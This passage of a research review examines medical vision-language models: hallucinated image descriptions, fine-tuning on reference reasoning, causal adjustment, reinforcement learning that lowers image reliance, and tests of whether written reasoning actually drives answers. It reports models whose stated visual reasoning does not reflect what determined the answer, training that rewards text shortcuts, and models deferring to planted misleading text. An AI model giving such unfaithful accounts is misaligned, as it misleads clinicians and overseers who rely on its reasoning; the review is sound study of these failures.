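| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.8% | 50.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 45.6% | 26.6% | 6.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Lingshu-7B | 52.7% | 52.2% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
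| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

These are averages over the four datasets for seven of the eleven models tested. MedGemma-4B's high reasoning rate is partly due to responses it failed to finish.

Right answers often come with false descriptions. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% of the questions correctly but hallucinated in 47.8% of its descriptions. Even if every wrong answer came with a false description, 26.4% of the questions would still have had a right answer and a false description.

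Yang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when they replaced the model's description, its recalled knowledge, or both with the correct reference version and let the model finish from there. The table shows the average gain in percentage points.

| Stage replaced | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MedFrameQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 15.5 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Knowledge | 4.6 | 12.3 | 15.7 | 33.4 |
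| Both | 20.0 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 43.4 |

On VQA-RAD, a reference description corrected 73% of the wrong answers, while reference knowledge corrected 29%. On MedXpertQA, the description corrected 42% and reference knowledge corrected 64%. This supports the view that poor descriptions limit reasoning on ordinary radiology questions, but missing knowledge seems to matter more on expert questions.

Replacing a stage can also do harm. On MedXpertQA, 22% of the models' correct answers became wrong when the reference description replaced their own. Some of these answers may have changed by chance, because the models generated text with some randomness. Giving each model its own description back would show how many answers change by chance.

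The gains may also be inflated because the reference stages can come close to stating the answer. One MedXpertQA question shows the hip X-ray of an adolescent athlete and asks which muscle caused the injury. The reference description places a loose fragment of bone just below the anterior inferior iliac spine, a bony point. The reference knowledge lists the muscles that attach to such points, including the rectus femoris at this one. A reader with no medical training could match the two. With both stages supplied, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MedXpertQA rose from 32.0% to 92.6%. This test can't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning is not the main bottleneck, because the last step is often just looking up the answer.

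### One model, trained five ways

The experiment fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5-9B, with 1,221 training examples from VQA-RAD and 10,187 from PathVQA. The versions differed in how much of the reference reasoning they learned to write.

| Training text | VQA-RAD accuracy | VQA-RAD visual hallucination | PathVQA accuracy | PathVQA visual hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 80.4% | 32.3% | 72.7% | 34.7% |
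| Answer only | 82.8% | 28.2% | 73.6% | 32.8% |
| Description | 82.2% | 22.8% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| Knowledge | 81.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% | 44.8% |
| Description and knowledge | 82.5% | 27.0% | 77.9% | 28.0% |
| All three stages | 83.7% | 22.6% | 78.8% | 27.6% |

Training on all three stages reduced false descriptions on both datasets more than training on answers alone did, which is evidence against Lin and colleagues' claim. The visual hallucination rate was 5.6 points lower than with answer-only training on VQA-RAD and 5.2 points lower on PathVQA. Knowledge hallucinations also fell, from 5.9% to 4.2% and from 11.6% to 7.8%.

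The fall on VQA-RAD from 28.2% to 22.6% is uncertain because the test set is small. The published percentages imply about 337 questions, so the fall is a difference of 19 descriptions. Treating the two sets of responses as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.6 ± 6.6 points, which includes zero, though a paired analysis might narrow it. Adding knowledge to the descriptions also raised the VQA-RAD rate from 22.8% to 27.0%, and adding the reasoning stage brought it back to 22.6%, which looks like noise. The similar fall on PathVQA is more convincing because its test set is much larger.

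Most of the benefit seems to come from the descriptions. On VQA-RAD, training on descriptions alone did as well as training on the full reasoning (22.8% versus 22.6%), and on PathVQA it produced more than half of the improvement over the untrained model. The model may just need training in describing images correctly, whether or not an argument follows the description.

Training on knowledge alone, by contrast, raised the rate of false descriptions on PathVQA from 34.7% to 44.8%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.7% to 75.6%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The model may have started to report a disease's typical features as visible because it was trained to recite them. It may also have lost some of its ability to write descriptions, since its training text contained none.

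*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) also reports a loss of this second sort. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on answers alone raised its two SLAKE scores from 37.2 to 80.0 and from 64.6 to 77.1, but the model lost the ability to point to its evidence. When asked to mark the relevant region with a box, it produced no usable box for any of 418 requests and gave answers such as "Left Lung" instead. Making 15% of the training examples about boxes restored this ability without lowering the SLAKE scores. The boxes were also more accurate than the original model's.

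### One family of models writes, trains and grades

ClinHallu could exaggerate the benefit of training on full reasoning because Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the reasoning for both the training and the test questions. The trained model was Qwen3.5-9B, and Qwen3.5-27B graded the outputs. A model trained on these texts learns to write like Qwen3.5-Plus, for example by mentioning and omitting the same parts of a scan. The judge then compares the trained model's description with another text by Qwen3.5-Plus, and may accept it more readily because the two are similar.

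The selection of questions adds to this. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the reasoning had the right format and supported the correct answer, which removed most of the questions that Qwen3.5-Plus got wrong. Neither criterion requires the description to be true. For example, reasoning that cites the wrong side of the chest but still gives the right answer about a left-sided effusion could pass, and its false description would become the reference.

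Human checks partly support the judge's labels. Two annotators with medical backgrounds graded a 10% sample, and they agreed with the judge on 91.7% of the visual labels (kappa 0.831) and with each other on 93.2%. That kappa is far higher than the 0.150 for the judge in HalluCXR. But the judge and the annotators disagreed on about 8% of descriptions, and the difference between full and answer-only training is only 5 to 6 points. If the judge's mistakes tended to favour descriptions that resembled the reference, they could account for much of that difference. Separate agreement figures for the answer-only and full-reasoning versions would show whether the judge had this bias.

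Two other results suggest that the improvement is at least partly real. Gemini 3 Flash, from a different company, had the lowest hallucination rates of all eleven models, so the judge doesn't simply prefer Qwen's style. Accuracy on PathVQA, where the correct answers come from the original dataset, also rose from 73.6% with answer-only training to 78.8% with the full reasoning. Even so, the improvement may come from what the larger model knew about the images rather than from practice in reasoning. A good test would use reasoning written by doctors, or at least a judge and reference texts from unrelated models.

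The ClinHallu and MedCausalX results conflict less than the claim about sequential reasoning suggests. Both teams reduced false statements by training a model on text that ties the answer to a description of the image. Neither tested whether the answers depend on the right evidence. They could test this by giving the answer-only and full-reasoning versions the same X-rays with the lesion erased, as Gurram and colleagues did with commercial models, and comparing how often each version still reports the lesion.

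### Causal adjustment without written reasoning

Some researchers try to remove spurious correlations by changing the network instead of training it to reason in words. One approach, backdoor adjustment, comes from causal statistics. It deals with a confounder *c*, something that influences both the image and the answer. With *V* for the image, *Q* for the question and *A* for the answer, an ordinary model learns

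*P*(*A* | *V*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*A* | *V*, *Q*, *c*) *P*(*c* | *V*, *Q*)

where the sum runs over the values of *c*. The adjustment replaces *P*(*c* | *V*, *Q*) with *P*(*c*), the frequency of the confounder in the data as a whole.

Suppose the confounder is whether the patient is in intensive care. Of the X-rays with a certain appearance, 90% come from intensive care, compared with 30% of all X-rays. Among patients whose X-rays look this way, 80% of those in intensive care and 20% of the others have the disease. An ordinary model would put the probability of disease at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. After adjustment, it would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. The 74% figure is correct at the hospital that supplied the data, but 38% may be better at a hospital where that appearance is no longer a sign of intensive care.

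*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined backdoor adjustment with a second technique for unrecorded confounders. Its network represents the known confounders by 64 clusters of image features and a list of common medical terms. The adjustment is only approximate because the network weights these differently for each image and question, whereas *P*(*c*) should be the same for every image. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.6% on SLAKE and from 59.9% to 66.4% on PathVQA. These gains are weak evidence that shortcuts disappeared, because a shortcut that works in the training data usually works on an ordinary test set too.

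SLAKE-CP is a better test because it rearranges SLAKE so that the common answers in the training set differ from those in the test set. The new method scored 52.9%, the best of the nine methods compared, but 35.7 points below its score on ordinary SLAKE. DeCoCT, an earlier causal method, also lost 35.7 points, falling from 84.9% to 49.2%. M3AE, which makes no causal adjustment, lost 37.9 points. The new method is therefore more accurate than DeCoCT on both versions, but shows no sign of depending less on how common each answer is.

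The same group had earlier tried front-door adjustment, which works through intermediate variables when the confounder is hidden. In *Structure causal models and LLMs integration in medical visual question answering*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared their model with and without this adjustment. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the adjustment raised accuracy from 79.9% to 85.5% on SLAKE and from 53.0% to 66.3% on ProbMed. Unlike the comparison behind the MedCausalX claim, this one isolates the effect of the causal component. But it also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model makes fewer false statements about the image.

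*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* reports a hallucination measure for a method without written reasoning, contrastive training that penalises answers relying on language shortcuts. The trained model's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5), and its hallucination measure was 8.0 points lower. However, its final answers became less sensitive to the image.

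## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: higher accuracy, less use of the image

RLVR rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. If the wording of a question is enough to find the answer, training can reward a model for ignoring the image. *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raised the suspicion that this happens in medical VQA. It found that a model improved more on questions about images after training on text-only questions than after training on questions with images.

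### Better results from training without images

Huang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL and prepared two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from written medical exams and one, with images, from PMC-VQA. They had the 3-billion-parameter version answer every question 16 times and kept the questions it got right between one and six times, to avoid those that were too easy or too hard. This left 16,512 exam questions and 115,456 from PMC-VQA. They ran RLVR with GRPO, giving a response +1 if its format and answer were both right, and −1 otherwise.

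The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.5% on six image benchmarks before training, 54.9% after RLVR on the exam questions and 53.7% after RLVR on PMC-VQA. Supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning lowered the average to 43.8% with the exam questions and 50.7% with PMC-VQA.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the exam questions have an advantage because they are better data, since people wrote them, while a language model generated PMC-VQA. Another possibility is that the benchmarks depend so heavily on skill with text that practice with images adds little.

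### Three versions of every image

In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Zafar and colleagues tested the second possibility on three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model: untrained, trained by RLVR on text, and trained by RLVR on images with text. They drew 100 questions each from PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Each model answered every question with the real image, with a uniform grey one, and with a "shuffled" one, which was another image picked at random from the same dataset. They used four main measures:

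- The visual reliance score is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the shuffled one.
- The blank drop is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the grey one.
- Image sensitivity is the share of questions on which the model gives a different answer when the image is shuffled, whether or not either answer is right.
- The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses that make a visual claim and keep the same answer when the image is shuffled.

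A program finds the visual claims by searching the written reasoning for statements that use words such as "visible", "left" or "irregular" and add information beyond the question.

| Measure | Untrained | RLVR on text | RLVR on images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Blank drop | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
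| Hallucinated visual reasoning | 38% | 40% | 43% |

After RLVR with images, accuracy was 2.3 points higher and image sensitivity was 8.4 points lower. Zafar and colleagues conclude that this training improves accuracy but makes the model rely less on the image, and that 60.2% of its answers ignore the image entirely. The model trained only on text shows neither change, which suggests that rewarding correct answers may not be enough to make a model neglect images.

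One of their examples also goes against the averages. The question was whether the liver was normal, and shuffling had replaced the abdominal CT with a chest X-ray. The model trained with images wrote that a chest X-ray was unsuitable and that it couldn't be sure. The model trained on text also wrote that a chest X-ray was unsuitable, but then described a liver of normal size and shape and answered that it was normal.

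All three models wrote out their reasoning under every condition, so the study compares kinds of training and can't show whether any model would have used the image more if it had answered directly.

### Two denominators for one rate

The hallucinated reasoning rates of 38% to 43% are shares of all responses, including those with no visual claim. The model trained with images made a visual claim in 280 of its 400 responses and kept its answer in 172 of those 280. Those 172 responses are 43% of all responses, but 61% of the responses that made a visual claim.

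Averaged over the four datasets, the share among responses with a visual claim was 54.5% for the untrained model, 53.4% after RLVR on text and 60.9% after RLVR with images. *Beyond Accuracy* mixes the two versions of this share in its prose, at one point giving 38–43% as a share of the responses with visual claims. Its formula and pseudocode also use different denominators.

Whether the model trained on text got worse depends on the denominator. Its hallucination rate rose from 38% to 40% of all responses but fell slightly among responses that made a visual claim. The overall rate rose because the model made visual claims more often, in 74% of responses instead of 68%.

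Neither version is very informative about the reasoning itself. The model trained with images kept its answer on 60.2% of all questions and on 60.9% of those where it made a visual claim, so making a claim was almost unrelated to whether the answer changed. It made a claim in 70% of responses. If the two were independent, 42% of responses (0.70 × 0.602) would have both a claim and an unchanged answer, close to the published 43%.

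The program also never checks whether a claim is true. Suppose a model describes clear lungs on a normal X-ray and answers that there is no pneumonia. If the shuffled image is another normal X-ray, the right answer is still no. When the model gives that answer, the program counts its reasoning as hallucinated, even though the description and both answers were correct.

### What a perfect model would score

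Zafar and colleagues treat an image sensitivity below 50% as a sign that answers don't depend on the image. But consider 100 yes/no questions, half with the answer yes, and a perfect reader who gets each question again with a random image. Let *q* be the share of the new images for which the correct answer is yes. The number of answers that change is

50 × (1 − *q*) + 50 × *q* = 50

whatever *q* is. A perfect reader therefore has an image sensitivity of 50%, and so does a coin toss. A model that ignores the image scores 0%, but nothing on the scale separates good reading from random answering. With four options, as in PMC-VQA, a coin-tosser's equivalent would change its answer 75% of the time.

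Most of the questions seem to have been yes/no questions, since the follow-up study describes all four test sets as closed-ended. If so, the untrained model's score of 48.2% was close to what a perfect reader would score, even though the model's accuracy was only 56.5%.

The visual reliance score is easier to interpret. It averages zero for a model that ignores the image or guesses at random, and a perfect reader would score 0.5 on balanced yes/no questions. On PathVQA, the model trained on text scored −0.09, answering 56% of questions correctly with the real slides and 65% with the wrong ones. Zafar and colleagues take this as evidence that the right image disrupted what the model had learned from text, but the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the negative score may well be due to chance. The other two models scored 0.00 and 0.04, which are also indistinguishable from zero. None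 of the three measurably benefited from having the right slide, which is a poor result, but the untrained model did no better than the others.

Accuracy on blank images needs the same correction for guessing as the mirage score. On VQA-RAD, guessing would get about 51% of yes/no questions right. The model trained on text scored 51% with a grey image and 63% with the original, so it kept 81% of its accuracy. Zafar and colleagues call this definitive evidence of answers that need only the text, but the untrained model also kept 81% (44% against 54%).

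### Which answers stopped changing

The fall in image sensitivity is the main finding, and *Beyond Accuracy* gives no interval for it. The untrained model changed its answer on 193 of the 400 questions, and the model trained with images did so on 159. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a fall of 8.5 ± 6.9 points, a range of about 2 to 15. A paired analysis could narrow this range. The fall is probably real for these two models, but there was only one training run of each kind, and another run might have given a different result.

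The published rates can also be used to work out which kinds of change became rarer. In the table, "right" means matching the reference answer for the original image.

| Change when the image was shuffled | Untrained | RLVR on images with text |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 107 | 93 |
| Wrong to right | 56 | 53 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 30 | 13 |
| All changes | 193 | 159 |

Half of the 34-question fall comes from 17 fewer switches between two wrong answers. A model that reads images well should change from a right answer to a wrong one when it no longer has the correct image. Those changes fell by only 14 questions, or 3.5 percentage points, with an interval of about ±6 points.

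The pattern is stronger on VQA-RAD, where image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, the largest drop on any dataset, while the visual reliance score rose from 0.09 to 0.17. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the reliance score can miss a loss of visual dependence. If all the questions had two possible answers, though, changes from right to wrong fell from 26% to 23% of answers, and changes from wrong to right fell from 17% to 6%. Most of the drop in sensitivity would then come from answers where the image had not helped the model.

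Reinforcement learning (RL) may have made the answers more consistent as well as less dependent on the image. In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) found that RL mainly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. On tasks similar to the training task, RL raised the accuracy of the model's first answer, but the gains were limited by how often at least one of 16 sampled answers was right. They also found that a simple classifier did not perform consistently better on image vectors from QoQ-Med, a medical model trained by RL, than on those from Qwen2.5-VL. A model that answers more consistently will change its answer less often when any part of the input changes, including the image.

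### How much accuracy improved

The rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% amounts to nine questions out of 400, which could easily be due to chance. On the complete test sets of the same four datasets, average accuracy fell from 62.3% for the untrained model to 60.6% after RLVR with images, in Huang and colleagues' figures. Jeddi and colleagues also measured a lower average over six benchmarks for MedVLThinker-7B (53.6%) than for the untrained model (56.5%).

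The apparent gain from reinforcement learning depends heavily on how a study prompts and scores the untrained model. On VQA-RAD, untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54% in Zafar and colleagues' 100-question sample, 68.8% in Huang and colleagues' evaluation and 74.0% in Jeddi and colleagues'. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Both RLVR models scored 63% in the 100-question sample and between 63% and 65% on the full set, so most of the apparent gain on VQA-RAD comes from the untrained model's unusually low score.

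### Learning the text of PMC-VQA

The best evidence that RLVR taught the model to answer from text comes from PMC-VQA, the dataset on which it trained.

| PMC-VQA accuracy | Real image | Blank image | Shuffled image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| RLVR on text | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| RLVR on images with text | 57% | 48% | 44% |

Random guessing would score 25%. RLVR with images raised accuracy by 7 points with the real image and by 19 points with a blank one. Even with only 100 questions, the 19-point rise is clearly above zero (the margin of error is roughly ±13 points). The model must have learned patterns in PMC-VQA's questions and options, even though the dataset's creators used a filter to remove questions answerable from text. The visual reliance score fell from 0.25 to 0.13.

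*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) used the same training algorithm, GRPO, on chest X-rays. Performance recovered on data that followed the labelling convention used in training, but here too the improvement did not carry over reliably to other datasets.

A model can learn from text alone and still need the image to apply what it has learned. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL by RLVR on geometry problems with either the real diagrams or grey rectangles in their place, then tested both versions with real diagrams. Training with grey rectangles produced 52% of the usual gain in the 3-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 7-billion-parameter model. When they removed the diagrams from the test, almost all of the smaller model's gain disappeared, whichever way they had trained it. MedVLThinker may likewise have needed images to apply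 what it learned from the exam questions.

*SeePhys Pro* (2026) attributes the gains from training without images mainly to clues in the wording. In its experiments with physics and mathematics problems, these gains shrank as more of the text was deleted.

Models trained on real images can also come to use the image less. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps on real diagrams, and its geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%. On a separate test, the model had to read a named point's coordinates from two plots that differed only in where the point was. It got both plots right in 45.5% of pairs before training and about 41% afterwards.

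Changing the questions reversed this. The new questions identified a point by description, such as the lowest in the plot, instead of by name, so the model had to find the point before reading its coordinate. With the same reward for correct answers and format, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey rectangles produced almost none of this gain. Adding captions that contained the answers to the training questions removed nearly two thirds of it, even though the images were still there.

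*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) has similar evidence from simple games. Training Qwen3-VL-4B to play one of them raised its accuracy on questions about the game's images from 42.2% to 51.9%, while tests of its vision encoder showed little change. So RLVR doesn't always reduce the use of images. A medical version of this test would need questions that nobody can answer from the wording alone, and PMC-VQA has too few of them.

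### CORAL: a reward for changing the answer

Zafar and a partly different team tried to change the reward instead. In July 2026, they introduced CORAL in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, along with more image conditions and measures. CORAL is the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a different reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes when another image replaces the real one

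The replacement is the most similar image in the pool that has a different reference answer, with similarity measured using CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors. For an X-ray with an effusion, the ideal replacement would be a nearly identical X-ray without one.

The selection rule doesn't guarantee this, because the other image's reference answer may belong to a different question. An X-ray whose answer to a question about fractures is "no" may also show an effusion. If the model were asked about an effusion, it would then earn a bonus for wrongly changing its answer. Some pairs have a similarity of 1.00, so the replacement may sometimes be the same image with a different question.

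The table uses image sensitivity in its original sense. The July study reverses it, reporting the share of answers that stay the same.

| Measure | Untrained | RLVR on images with text | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, blank image | 43.5% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Visual reliance score | 0.128 | 0.100 | 0.165 |
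| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 39.8% | 30.2% |
| Wrong with real image, right with shuffled | 14.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |

CORAL was more accurate than the untrained model and had a lower visual hallucination rate (last row), and both differences are statistically significant. Its visual reliance score also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The July study's visual hallucination rate is the earlier study's "visual harm rate" under a new name, and it doesn't measure whether a model describes things that aren't in the image.

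The extra reward was meant to increase image sensitivity, but sensitivity fell, a change Zafar and colleagues call unfavourable. Accuracy with a blank image rose by 7.5 points, slightly more than with the real one, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that the model reads images better. CORAL's training pools also came from three of the four test datasets. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose by 6 points, with an interval that includes zero. Isolating the effect of the extra reward would require a model trained on the same questions without it.

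When the image is missing, the RLVR model scores far higher than the untrained model, but much of that gap may come from the untrained model declining to answer rather than from RLVR improving blind answering. The untrained model's 34.5% is below what guessing would get on this mix of questions, which is about 44% if three of the sets are yes/no. With a blank image, the two models are less than three points apart.

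Even with the new measures, it is still unclear how to interpret the old ones. Zafar and colleagues mention a calibration on synthetic data but report no figures from it. They also describe a shuffled image as the original cut into small squares and rearranged, whereas the March study describes it as a different image. The results for the three older models are the same in both studies, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

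CORAL writes no reasoning before its answer, because its training data had none. Its results therefore can't show whether chain of thought helps or hurts a model's use of images, and Zafar and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### Rewarding image use while keeping the reasoning

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the written reasoning in *Thinking with Deltas* and compared their method with ordinary RLVR on the same questions, the control that CORAL lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the training sets of the four datasets. Their method rewards correct answers and also trains the model to change the probabilities it assigns to its words when random patches of the image are hidden, but to keep them similar when the image only has some noise added.

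Average accuracy was 59.5% before training, 70.4% with ordinary GRPO and 76.4% with the full method. Hiding patches without the noise component gave 74.3%. Hiding 60% of the patches in medical images instead of 20% lowered accuracy to 71.4%. Gao and colleagues suggest that hiding more patches destroys small details such as lesions.

This is better evidence than CORAL's that a training signal tied to the image can help a model that reasons in words. But the medical scores come from unaltered images, and no one counted false statements in the reasoning. Random patches may miss the lesion, so the model could learn to react to any damage to the image. Gurram and colleagues similarly criticize methods like CORAL because accuracy on unaltered images can't distinguish a model that answers "absent" more often overall from one that does so when the finding is gone. Their matched edits, one over the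 lesion and one elsewhere, would test both methods for this difference.

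## Editing the reasoning text: whether the answer depends on it

Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning, just as erasing a lesion shows whether the answer depends on that part of the image.

Researchers do this in two ways. Some cut the chain short, delete a step or change a fact in it, then have the model answer again. Others leave the chain alone and plant a cue, such as a note with the wrong answer, in the question or the image. They then check whether the answer follows the cue and whether the chain mentions it. (The hallucinated visual reasoning rate comes from changing only the image, so it can't show whether the answer used the chain.)

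A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call a chain decorative if it has no effect on the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what determined the answer. A decorative chain can still be true and can help a doctor check the answer.

### One edited sentence

Suppose an X-ray shows fluid at the base of the left lung, and a model is asked whether there is a pleural effusion. The model writes "There is a left effusion" and answers yes. A researcher changes the sentence to "There is no effusion" and has the model answer again. Whether the answer changes or stays the same, there are several possible explanations.

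| New answer | Possible explanation | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| No | The answer normally depends on the chain | Move reasoning the model wrote itself to another prompt |
| No | The model follows whatever text it receives | Present the same sentence as someone else's note |
| No | The edited sentence gives away the answer | Supply only the word "no" |
| No | The model was unsure, and any change would tip it | Reword the original sentence without changing its meaning |
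| Yes | The model takes its answer directly from the image | Replace the X-ray with a grey image |
| Yes | The model takes its answer from the question | Ask the question with no image or chain |
| Yes | The model detects that the sentence contradicts the X-ray | Let it keep writing, and look for a correction |
| Yes | Other sentences in the chain still imply an effusion | Edit those too |

It may be better for the patient if the model keeps its answer, because the edited sentence is false. A model that changed its answer to match every such edit would get a perfect score for using its reasoning but would be wrong about the effusion.

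### Reasoning or deference

When editing the reasoning changes the answer, the model may just be deferring to the text it is given, which is a serious possibility in medicine. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models a chest X-ray with clinical text and asked whether the patient's X-ray was normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but was still 82% when the X-ray was swapped instead. GPT-5 also scored 83% from the text alone, so a model that ignored the X-ray would score about 17% with the opposite text. GPT-5's 18% is close to that, even though it scored 67% from the X-ray alone.

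In July 2026, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tried to separate such deference from real use of the reasoning. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B on about 500 closed questions each from VQA-RAD. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning and records the answer that a reader of the new version would give.
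3. The test keeps only the questions for which that answer differs from the one the model gives with its original reasoning.
4. The model receives the edited text in one of two ways. It appears either in the prompt, labelled as evidence, or in the place where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model has only to write the answer.

The controls change one thing at a time. A paraphrase with the same clinical facts measures how often rewording alone changes the answer. Replacing the real image with a grey one shows how much the real image keeps the model from following the edited text. Another version removes the basic evidence prompt's instruction to answer only from the text. With that instruction removed, the same text is also tested under different source labels. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

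| Text the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, as evidence | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Edited, as evidence, with the instruction | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| The same, with a grey image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Edited, as evidence, without the instruction | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| Labelled "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| Labelled as a senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| Labelled as a medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
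| Paraphrase, in the place of the model's reasoning | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Edited, in the place of the model's reasoning | 76.2% | 61.6% |

The paraphrases rule out instability alone as the explanation for the changed answers. Removing the instruction made no significant difference to LLaVA-Med's rate but lowered MedGemma's by 9 points, so that much of MedGemma's compliance came from following the instruction. LLaVA-Med changed its answer four times as often when the text replaced its reasoning as when the text was only labelled as its own.

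Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on most of these questions, and that LLaVA-Med does not defer to authority. Their evidence for the second conclusion covers only their two labels. *EchoBench* (2025) reports that LLaVA-Med v1.5 gave in to misleading prompts more than 95% of the time. Dropping one instruction also removes only the deference caused by that instruction, so a model may still follow the text just because it is there.

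Another problem with the first conclusion is that many of the edits nearly state the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words, and one example was only a statement that the heart appears enlarged. Reversing that statement answers a question about whether the heart is enlarged. About 60% of the edits to LLaVA-Med's reasoning changed whether something was present, and with the text in the reasoning position, the model adopted the new answer for 86.0% of them. The published figures imply a rate of about 55% for the other edits.

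A useful control is to give the model an answer without any reasoning. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) did this in November 2026 in *Beyond What They Say*, though none of their images were medical. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 questions about recoloured everyday photographs, with cues pointing to a wrong answer. The model got 30 right when they inserted its own reasoning from a run without the cues, and 38 right when they inserted only its answer from that run. It got 1 right when they removed the parts of the reasoning that identified the answer. The remaining text was mostly generic, so a detailed description might have helped more. Still, most of the benefit of the full reasoning could have come from the answer it contained.

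Edits that swapped left and right had the least effect. In the reasoning position, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of 29 such edits and MedGemma followed 47.4% of 38. Bhowal and colleagues suspect that the models represent sides poorly, which would be worrying for surgery. But moving an effusion from left to right doesn't change the answer to whether there is one, so if GPT-4o-mini sometimes recorded the wrong implied answer, a model that reasoned correctly would be counted as ignoring its chain. No clinician checked the edits, and both samples were small.

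### When removing the reasoning changes nothing

Xu and colleagues tested 14 language models on text-only medical exam questions. They truncated reasoning chains, deleted or reordered steps and replaced decisive words, then let each model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. The chains therefore seem to have contributed little. However, each model still had the full question and could have worked out the missing steps again.

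Their headline figure is less convincing. They also edited the questions, for example by changing a patient's age or reversing the severity of a disease. In 72.9% of cases, the chain did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same, which they call decoupling. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute disease and chose the drug for it. The model misread the question, but its answer follows from the chain, so the example doesn't suggest that it ignored its reasoning. Two clinicians also checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so most answers did not need to change.

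Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found cases in which the reasoning did carry an error into the answer. Their questions also had no images. They added a misleading sentence to each question and collected 40 reasoning chains in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, reached the wrong answer without mentioning that sentence. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. The misleading sentence was gone, so any shift towards the wrong answer had to come from the reused reasoning.

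The wrong answer reached 50% probability about 35% of the way through a typical chain when the misleading sentence was invented clinical evidence, and 72% of the way through when the sentence only asserted the answer. This is stronger evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning than an edited chain gives, because the model wrote every word itself. But the 40 chains came from one model and were selected because they had gone wrong, and their later parts may simply have stated the answer.

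The two studies are compatible. A model that can get the answer from the question may not need a correct reasoning chain, but a chain that supports a false claim may still mislead it.

When questions include images, how much the answer depends on the chain varies with the model and the task. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut chains short in general models. On mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became more accurate as they received more of their chain, while the accuracy of ordinary models hardly changed. On school science questions, most models of both kinds did nearly as well with only the first steps. Many had already reached their final answer by then, and later steps mostly reinforced it. *CORA* (2026) reports that when the chain and the answer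 of a model trained by RLVR disagree, the answer is more often correct. At least when the two disagree, the model did not get its answer by following the chain to its conclusion.

### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

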